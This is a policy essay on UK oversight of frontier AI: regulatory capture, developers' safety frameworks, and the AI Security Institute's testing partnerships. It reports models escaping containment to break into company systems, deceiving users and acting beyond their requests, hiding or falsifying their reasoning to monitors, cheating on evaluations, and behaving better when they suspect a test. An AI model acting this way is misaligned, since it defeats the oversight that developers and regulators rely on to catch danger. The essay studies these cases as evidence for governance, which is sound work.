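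Experts do not agree that industry experts should be in charge. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) used a Policy Delphi, which questions a panel of experts over several rounds, to study the future of European AI governance. The panel strongly disagreed that policy should rely mainly on industry self-regulation, which one member called "wholly unsuitable" because of competition. One panel does not settle the matter, but because experts disagree, anyone who argues for deferring to them needs to specify which experts they mean.

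The best reply on Schmidt's side is that authority without understanding can be a formality. If a minister approves an assessment she cannot follow, whoever wrote it has made the real decision. Qureshi similarly complains that a government without the best people ends up "outsourcing policy work you cannot fully understand". This is a serious objection to putting a minister in charge without competent advisers, but a much weaker reason to give developers the final say, because doing so would make a hidden loss of public control official.

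The case for partnership avoids most of these objections because it requires only that developers know things an overseer needs to know. It does not require that government be hopeless or that knowledge confer authority. But it leaves open whether the overseer should have to rely on developers to share what they know voluntarily.

### What an ill-informed regulator can do

A regulator that does not understand AI can itself do harm. Andrulis gave the Lords committee examples from the draft of the European Union's AI Act. The draft placed duties on general-purpose models regardless of how they were used. Tuning a model for good behaviour can limit it in other work, and a customer designing business processes does not care whether the model might insult someone. The draft also required documentation of training data, which he thought made little difference, but not openness about methods, which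 he thought would help. He feared that Europe, already behind the United States and China, was diverting its creative energy into compliance.

Andrulis ran a company that the law would burden, and he predicted the law's effects before it was final. Even so, legislators who do not understand a technology could easily impose expensive duties that fail to address its risks. In frontier safety, false reassurance is the more worrying mistake. A regulator that relied on a superficial test could approve a dangerous model, which people would then trust more than if nobody had tested it.

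Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that government should first build public capability, then regulate quickly where things go wrong, and that "static forms of regulation" may not suit what is coming. This advice is sensible for technical detail, but it applies less to basic powers, because a right to examine a model does not go out of date the way a list of required tests does.

Too much regulation can lead to deaths as well as financial losses, for instance if it delays a medical use of AI. But Parliament can repeal a bad rule, whereas nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it. The shortage of public experts is therefore a reason to write simpler laws and hire better regulators, not to let companies decide on releases they profit from.

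### How an overseer comes to serve the industry

Working closely with developers carries the risk of regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, the economist George Stigler expected regulation to serve mainly the industry it covered. The state can do things that companies want, such as keeping out new competitors. A few companies with a lot at stake will organise to get such favours, while millions of consumers, who each lose a little, will not. This can happen without anyone being ignorant or corrupt. Stigler's theory suggests that a large AI developer might welcome strict licensing if smaller rivals could not afford it.

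Later writers described forms of capture that depend more on knowledge. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for gaining control of rule-making by flooding officials with material. American agencies have to consider what companies send them, and companies have little reason to be brief. A developer could bury one weak safeguard in ten thousand pages of test results, and a small agency might never find it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a simpler route, in which policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek help from dominant technology companies that have interests of their own. It also argues that fast innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources make capture more likely, and frontier AI has all three.

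Officials can also come to see the world as the industry does. James Kwak, another legal scholar, called this "cultural capture" in a 2014 essay about financial regulators. He thought that people are more easily persuaded by those they identify with, look up to or know socially. Hiring from developers is the quickest way for AISI to gain expertise, but it also brings in developers' assumptions just as quickly. Selling shares, as Ian Hogarth did with his stake in Anthropic, removes a financial conflict but does not change how a person sees the industry.

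A House of Lords report of February 2024 recommended protecting both AISI and its parent department against capture. The concern persists. In September 2026 Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether some conflicts are too serious for a person to manage by stepping out of particular decisions. The case shows how small a pool of people the government and the companies draw on, but it is not evidence that anyone has captured AISI, because ARIA does not oversee developers.

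For their 2024 study *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen said that industry influences policy through agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems governments take up. Nine named information management, and seven named the high status that officials give to people in the industry. These figures reflect what experts worry about rather than how often capture happens. AISI's readiness to report safety gaps in every leading model is evidence against capture by developers, but outsiders cannot fully judge because AISI keeps much of its work private.

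Some opponents of regulation cite this danger as a reason not to have a government regulator at all. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that AI companies would not be the only ones pressing a central regulator for favours. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies might all want it to protect them from competition with AI. That is a good reason to give an overseer a narrow job, such as preventing severe harm, so that it has fewer favours to hand out. But it doesn't support Schmidt's conclusion. If the danger is that developers might gain control of their overseer, putting them in charge would give them that control from the start.

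### Self-regulation under a public threat

Ian Ayres, an American law professor, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, offered a way to use companies' knowledge without simply trusting them. Their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992) describes enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, the regulator persuades. If a company does not respond, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, then prosecution, and at the top it can revoke the company's licence. It moves back down when the company cooperates. Persuasion works better because companies know the regulator can impose these penalties.

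The middle steps of the pyramid matter as much as the top, because a regulator whose only sanction is to shut a company down will hardly ever use it, and the company knows this. Sir Philip Hampton's 2005 review of inspection and enforcement and a later review of penalties led to the Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008, which in effect wrote the pyramid into British law.

Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", which fits frontier AI well. Each company writes its own safety rules, the regulator approves them or sends them back, and breaking the approved rules is an offence. Developers already write safety frameworks, so much of the drafting is done. But AISI can only persuade developers, and no other public body in Britain can reject a framework for being too weak or punish a developer for ignoring it.

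The scheme still needs public experts to notice when a company has written itself an easy rule. Regular contact between the regulator and companies also brings back the risk of capture. To counter this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a place in the negotiations and the same right to take a company to court. That would be hard to copy in full for frontier AI, because some test results could help an attacker. A few outside groups with security clearance might fill part of this role. Banking, aviation and building show what can happen when public oversight in such an arrangement is weak.

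### A simple model of deterrence

A little arithmetic shows why a public threat needs both expertise and legal power. The model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A developer can save an amount *c* by skipping a safeguard. The overseer catches it with probability *p* and then imposes a penalty *F*. A developer that cares only about money will comply if the penalty it expects is at least as large as the saving:

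*pF* ≥ *c*

The smallest penalty that deters is therefore *c* divided by *p*. The table shows it for a saving of £40 million.

| Chance of catching the developer (*p*) | Smallest penalty that deters (*F*) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | £4 billion |
| 0.1 | £400 million |
| 0.5 | £80 million |
| 1 | £40 million |

Better experts raise *p*, and an Act of Parliament can raise *F*. Because the model multiplies the two, raising either adds more to the expected penalty when the other is larger. Raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.2 adds £8 million if the fine is £80 million, but £40 million if the fine is £400 million. If either is zero, the expected penalty is zero and nothing is deterred, however skilled the overseer's staff or large its fines.

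Legal power can raise *p* as well. Suppose the overseer sees the relevant evidence one time in five, and its experts spot the problem in half of those cases. Then *p* is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. If a law guaranteed that the overseer always saw the evidence, the same experts would catch half of all cases, and the necessary penalty would fall from £400 million to £80 million.

A legal cap on fines can also weaken deterrence. If the cap were 10% of global revenue, as in the Online Safety Act, a developer with revenue of £4 billion would face a fine of at most £400 million, and *p* would have to be at least 0.1. For a developer with revenue of £300 million, the cap would be £30 million. Since that is less than the saving, a fine could not deter the developer even if the overseer caught it every time. The overseer would need another sanction, such as the power to stop a release.

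Real companies care about more than fines. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington observed that firms mostly complied with American environmental regulations even though inspections were infrequent, punishment was rare and fines were low. Reputation may be part of the explanation. If exposure would cost a developer £80 million in lost business, a *p* of 0.5 is enough to deter it without a fine. Concern for reputation may also help to explain why developers have changed models after AISI's tests, though the threat of exposure works only if the overseer is willing to publish its findings.

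Legal liability can add to the pressure, because people harmed by a model may sue. But they have to prove what caused the harm, and a company cannot pay out more than it has. Penalties also deter only a developer that knows it is cutting a corner. If it wrongly believes that a safeguard works, the threat of a fine changes nothing, but a skilled tester can help a great deal by showing it the flaw. Expertise is valuable in such cases even without legal power, and they probably account for much of what AISI has achieved.

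The most serious omission is irreversible harm. A penalty is imposed after the event and works by deterring the developer beforehand. If the developer miscalculates and its model helps someone start a pandemic, a £400 million fine will not undo the deaths. For such risks, an overseer must be able to find the problem and stop the release before the harm occurs.

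## How well do developers oversee themselves?

For most frontier models, only the developer can both find a serious danger and stop the release in time. Its safety framework describes how it plans to do this.

### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes a good example, because in 2026 a model reached one of its highest thresholds for the first time. The version OpenAI adopted in April 2025 tracks three dangerous abilities: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyber attacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, called High and Critical. The model was Astra, which OpenAI launched in September as GPT-6 Astra. The process has five steps:

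1. OpenAI sets the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical in cyber security if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.
2. OpenAI's staff test the model. In August they could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, so the company slowed its release, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. After more tests, OpenAI announced on 1 September that it believed Astra had reached the threshold.
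3. The result triggers safeguards. A High model needs them before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. OpenAI brought in new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.
4. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders then decide, and a committee of the board can review what they decide.
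5. OpenAI publishes an account. For Astra it announced a broad release, with the strongest cyber abilities going only to trusted testers at first.

No outsider had to agree that Astra had crossed the threshold, or that the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI can also change the threshold. It had a sensible reason to update its framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. But when it said in August that it was rewriting the framework, it was still using it to assess Astra.

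However, OpenAI did rate Astra as Critical, although a lower rating would have been more convenient. It could have argued that Astra fell just short of that threshold, and nobody outside the company would have been well placed to contradict it.

### What developers can do that outsiders cannot

A developer can test a model during training, read its written reasoning, change it and stop the run without anyone's permission. AISI usually gets access to a model when it is nearly finished. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a cyber test in July in which the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. Only OpenAI could have contained those models, and it failed to. It was also the only organisation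 that could change how it ran the next test.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work on models. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety. Four days earlier Anthropic had published a 186-page report and said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards the report set out. The two companies have different models, so both may have been right. But each company alone decided whether it needed to pause, and officials in Whitehall had little evidence beyond the companies' own statements.

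The best evidence for self-oversight came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, due out in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had not quite met the bar. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked without checking back. Citing the Wall Street Journal, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected a big improvement in handling tasks without human help. A model that works alone for longer has more chances to do things nobody asked for, so the fault was closely related to the model's selling point.

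OpenAI made this decision while preparing to sell shares to the public, though no British law required it to. The decision is evidence against the view that developers will release anything.

This is still one decision, and it hurt OpenAI's business less than it might have. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for only a few weeks, so OpenAI still had a current product, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The standard itself bothers me more than the commercial harm.

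The 2025 framework has no threshold for deception, so the decision was based on a standard that managers could set or lower themselves and that outsiders could not read or check.

Developers can still use a model that they hold back from release. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic called it a routine research model that it had never meant to release, so it is not an example of restraint, but it does show how much a developer can do with a powerful model before any decision about releasing it.

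### The Seoul commitments

Safety frameworks became standard after 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to publish a framework and to say at what point a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Hardly any company had quantified the risk it would tolerate.

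These scores are for documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. The criteria also come from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers understand their machines far better than anyone understands a frontier model. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a company is reckless, but much stronger evidence that outsiders cannot hold it to its promise. If a company never stated a limit, nobody can show that it exceeded one.

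A British dispute also involved vague commitments. In August 2025, Time reported that 60 UK parliamentarians had signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March without a safety report and published a short one about three weeks later. It had described the March version as experimental, though that label made little difference to people already using the model. Google maintained that it was keeping its commitments, and it could argue this because they call for public transparency but set no deadline.

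### Rules that companies can rewrite

In late February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that might cause a catastrophe. It now promises to delay such a model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The promise therefore applies when a delay would do the least harm to Anthropic's competitive position, and it lapses when Anthropic itself decides that a rival has caught up.

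OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a similar exception. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided it says so publicly and judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if the most careful company stops while others carry on, less careful companies take the lead and the careful one loses its influence over how the technology develops. But every developer can tell itself that it is the careful one. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that all the companies "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was merely the most striking case because it had talked most about safety.

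The people who apply the rules change too. Johannes Heidecke, who preceded Jain as OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in 2026, as did Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams there. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). It is odd that outsiders have to rely on press reports and a denial to learn whether a company still has the team that assesses its catastrophic risks.

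### What employees and former employees report

On 13 October, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI, called risk tolerance across the industry "catastrophically high". *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026) reports that he had felt pressure to soften his public statements and alleged that the company had blocked publication of some internal research and forecasts.

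Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, described resistance inside the company to calling its technology dangerous. He left in late 2024 and acknowledged that the culture might have changed since, so his account may be out of date. People who resign over safety are also not a random sample of staff. Their accounts best support the narrower point that if a company discourages its researchers from writing down bad news, its published safety reports will be incomplete, even if the people who compile them are honest.

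More recent evidence comes from people who may still work at the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Mills reported that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want their companies to stop training new models. Several said executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become.

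The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Their doubts do not prove that self-oversight has failed, since the models they worry about are still unreleased. The report's claims about testing are more damaging. The sources say the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it to the people monitoring them. Full access to a model gives its developer a great advantage over AISI, but that advantage is smaller if the model can mislead the people who have access.

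In reply, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. These are reasonable answers, but neither company said who would check. Gioino (2026) reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that, a week before the MPs' hearing, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell New York City Council how big the risk was. Perhaps nobody can, but a company that cannot estimate a risk is poorly placed to assure the public that it is acceptable.

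### Can one company keep a costly promise?

Before the October hearing, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked developers what prevents competition from "producing a race to the bottom in safety" (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). An invented example shows why this is hard to answer. Suppose that releasing a model now, instead of waiting for better safeguards, adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would wipe out the developer, worth £100 billion, and cost the world £1 trillion in total. The expected loss from releasing now is then £1 billion for the developer and £10 billion for the world as a whole.

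Now suppose that waiting costs the developer £500 million if its rivals also wait, but £2 billion if they release their models and take its customers. A developer that cares only about money will wait in the first case and release in the second, although the public would want it to wait in both. If a rival's model could cause the same disaster, waiting alone achieves less.

In this example, the promise can fail even if no company has bad intentions. Each would willingly wait if it could count on the others to do the same. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher named Marks gave a similar account of the real industry in September, saying that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

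Companies have some reasons to hold back even if their rivals don't. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its August pause. Customers may also reward restraint. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts after the company refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. But the military still found a supplier. Hours after the refusal, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

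Stock markets may make it harder for developers to delay a release. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic has since gone public, so it now has to explain to shareholders a delay that its founders might once have accepted quietly.

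The developers partly agree with this diagnosis. OpenAI has urged governments to act now, strengthen public bodies that test models before release, and "shift incentives" so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. This documentation would be modelled on the safety case, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make a safety case as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

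Such appeals could be self-serving, as Stigler's theory of capture would suggest. But a developer in the invented example would also sincerely want a rule that binds everyone, because it cuts the cost of waiting from £2 billion to £500 million. The difficulty is agreeing on the rule. After the October hearing, Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, complained of "disarray among the tech giants" over what was needed. The committee has since recommended legal duties.

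A common rule would also need someone to check that each company followed it. A developer that suspects its rivals of cheating faces the £2 billion choice again, and it has no more right than AISI to inspect their laboratories.

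## What do AISI's partnerships with developers achieve, and how secure are they?

The leading AI developers let AISI test their models, often before release. AISI has reported dozens of flaws for them to fix and published research with them. Very little of this cooperation is legally enforceable, and AISI has no right to enter a developer's laboratory.

### What the agreements promise

Three memoranda cover the main partnerships. Peter Kyle and Dario Amodei signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) in February. The government published DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) in July and DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) in December.

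| Developer | Date | Offer to AISI | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 February 2025 | Continued joint research on what models can do and their security risks | None given |
| OpenAI | 21 July 2025 | Possibly a new programme for sharing technical information | None given |
| Google DeepMind | 11 December 2025 | "Priority technical access" to frontier models, joint research, and information on signs that AI progress is speeding up | 36 months |

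The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda do not mention access to models. Google DeepMind's does, but it does not guarantee AISI access before public release. None specifies how many days AISI gets to test a model, which version it tests, who may publish the results or what happens if the two sides disagree about them. All three are voluntary and not legally binding, and DSIT, which signed them for the government, no longer exists.

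Developers have given AISI access to their models for testing. Google DeepMind has worked with AISI on testing its most capable models since November 2023, according to the company's own account, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). By the end of 2024, AISI and its American counterpart had jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release.

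Google DeepMind also has a separate research agreement with AISI. Isaac and Larter describe shared access to the company's models, data and ideas, and AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* presents the sharing as two-way. Both sides plan joint publications, and one of the first subjects is how to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. No outsider could study this properly without the company's help.

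The three memoranda cover more than safety. In one, Google DeepMind and the government agreed to explore a "Gemini for Government" service, and the company will try to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. Under the same memorandum, taking part will neither help nor harm Google when it competes for public contracts. That protects rival suppliers, but it is still awkward for the government to challenge a company's test results while asking it for help with schools.

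It is hard to establish how much AISI can see inside the companies. On its website, AISI claims "privileged access to their development approaches", but The Star reported that its researchers learn nothing about how developers train the leading models. Both could be true if AISI sees how developers guard their models but not how they train them. In July 2026, for example, AISI described attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI systems. Those monitors are not part of any product AISI could buy.

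### From access to result

AISI's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 1 December 2026, is a good example of what the access makes possible. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated computer network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. Many tests of this kind contain weaknesses planted for the model to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy had no planted way in and its design had been through a security review, so the model had to find a route by itself.

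AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot do. If a model refuses to attack a network, testers learn only that the safeguards worked that time. To judge how serious the risk is, a government needs to know what the model could do for someone who got past them.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, the September model, succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model AISI included for comparison, failed every time.

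Twelve runs are not many, but they are enough to make a lucky streak unlikely. If the runs are independent and a model succeeds in each with probability *q*, the chance of 12 successes in a row is *q*¹², which is below 5% for any *q* under about 0.78. It is therefore reasonable to think that GPT-6.2 Astra would get in at least three times out of four under the same conditions.

Those conditions were easier than a real attack. Thesis9 points out that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. Even so, AISI had expected the range to last for some time, and the first models from the new generation beat it at the first attempt. AISI estimates that the length of the cyber tasks models can handle doubles every five months, which is how long the range took to build. By the time a test designed for current models is ready, new models may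 therefore be able to handle tasks twice as long.

The National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. OpenAI did not have to respond, and it had already released both models, one in September and the other in November, when AISI published. AISI may well have told the company sooner, because its findings feed into "day-to-day engagement" with developers and help them make deployment decisions, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

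### What each side gains

AISI supplies developers with skilled attackers who report the weaknesses they find instead of exploiting them. Anthropic and OpenAI both described such work in autumn 2025. According to Whittaker's summary in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, the companies gave AISI and the American testing body access so that they could try to break the safeguards.

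Anthropic said the government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past safeguards that works for many harmful requests. The company restructured its safeguards to deal with the underlying weakness instead of blocking that one method. OpenAI credited AISI with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering fixes.

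Those are the companies' own accounts, and a company is unlikely to publicise a warning that it ignored. There is some independent evidence that safeguards have improved. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some kinds of malicious request, getting past the later model's safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort. AISI cannot take all the credit, since developers have their own teams who test safeguards by attacking them, and a comparison of two models is weak evidence about the rest. But the documented fixes show that a public body without legal powers can make models safer.

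Developers also gain publicity. Isaac and Larter call Gemini 3 Google DeepMind's "most intelligent and secure model to date" and, in the same sentence, mention tests by outside organisations such as Apollo Research. This is not dishonest, but AISI does not approve models, and readers can easily take "AISI tested it" to mean "AISI approved it".

The partnerships give the government early warning of what is coming and staff who have worked on unreleased models. AISI can also publish results that developers may not welcome. In July 2026 it reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. On 28 September it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Despite this unfavourable finding, AISI was able to test OpenAI's next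 model with the safeguards off.

### How access stopped and came back

The trouble in September 2026 came from the US government. By July the Trump administration was already dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Over the summer it had also banned exports of an earlier generation of Anthropic's Mythos model, and later lifted the ban.

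On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). AISI was not one of them. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI before a release. The Cabinet Office would say only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with developers, including Anthropic.

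Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that Anthropic had "declined to submit" Mythos 5.1. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that AISI did not get the model, but it is less clear whether Anthropic had a free choice. The company had announced that only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 for the moment, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. But AISI did test OpenAI's Astra that same week, so either the US government treated the two companies differently or they interpreted its wishes differently. There is little evidence, but American policy probably explains more of this than any quarrel between Anthropic and AISI.

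On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed Politico's report on 25 September. A senior official's explanation began, "Because they're American companies", and the stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

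Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Kelly may have counted one case twice, because Politico's example of Anthropic's apparent compliance was Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had held back three weeks earlier.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. The often-cited figure of 17 days is the gap between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was probably longer, since the request must have come before Politico heard about it, and 40 days passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and the news of the reversal.

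The American concern was reasonable, because a government that learns a model can break into well-defended networks will want to protect its own systems first. But British hospitals and banks face the same attackers, and AISI gets early access partly to give their defenders time to prepare. Once a model is on sale, AISI can use it like any other customer, but only with the safeguards on. It can also test open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If every partnership ended, AISI would still learn what frontier models can do, but months late.

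The reversal, as described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), allows American developers to share models with AISI without defying the administration, but does not oblige them to. Anthropic has resumed sharing, and AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. However, the White House could make the same request before the next launch, and a British law might only subject the companies to conflicting demands from two governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted and should build up work that does not depend on it.

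### Short tests and suspicious models

Even when AISI gets access to a model, it may have little time to test it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and, according to Jones, AISI tested it that week. AISI published its finding about supply-chain attacks 25 days after the release, and the Zero Energy results 89 days after. The tests may have finished much earlier, and OpenAI may have seen the results in private. But a hospital deciding in the first three weeks whether to give the model access to its systems would have had neither result.

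More testing time would help most when results look reassuring, because a short test, like a low-budget one, can miss what a model can do. AISI has released optstop, a program that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough and continues where uncertainty is high. This helps AISI learn more from a short period of access, but it cannot help when the developer changes the model at the last minute, as may have happened with GPT-5.5.

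A newer problem is that models often suspect they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test can make the result unreliable.

As an invented example, suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks unless it suspects a test, in which case it never does. If it is suspicious in 96% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.4% of them (10% of the remaining 4%), while ordinary users could see a rate close to 10%. The real gap may be much smaller, because a model can consider that it is in a test without believing it or acting differently.

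Disguising the test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw into a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of the human operators and a timeline of some of the institute's research.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects some tests far more than others. A model cannot break into Zero Energy by pretending, so suspicion does little to undermine that result, although testers still have to rule out cheating. Tests of behaviour are easier to undermine. AISI and Anthropic both found that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but disagreed about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A minister reading their reports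 is unlikely to be able to settle a question on which two expert teams with good access disagree.

In July 2026, a model acted against a real software project during one of AISI's evaluations. Public testers therefore need to contain models as well as the developers they check do.

### People who move between the two sides

The partnerships depend on trust between people, many of whom have worked on both sides. Jade Leung, now AISI's vice-chair, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, who have served as AISI's chief scientist and research director, previously led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford between them. AISI needs such people, despite the risk of cultural capture.

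The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to step aside from the decision, which works on a large committee with varied business but less well in a small organisation that studies a handful of companies. If everyone who had worked at OpenAI stayed away from its models, AISI would lose the staff who best know where to look. Publishing results is a better protection, because outsiders can then judge whether AISI is going easy on anyone. Its critical findings about GPT-6 Astra suggest that it isn't.

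Conflicts of interest are harder to manage when they come from an official's possible future job than from a past one. Officials can sell their shares, but they can't be made to give up hope of a better-paid job with a developer. The civil service's business appointment rules let the government delay some moves or attach conditions to them. A strict delay would protect AISI's independence but would deter recruits who plan to stay only a short time.

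Matt Clifford's case is different because he planned to hold both roles at once, lobbying for Anthropic while chairing the public research funder ARIA. Much of the research ARIA pays for involves AI, and its chair could learn things about other organisations' work that would be valuable to a developer.

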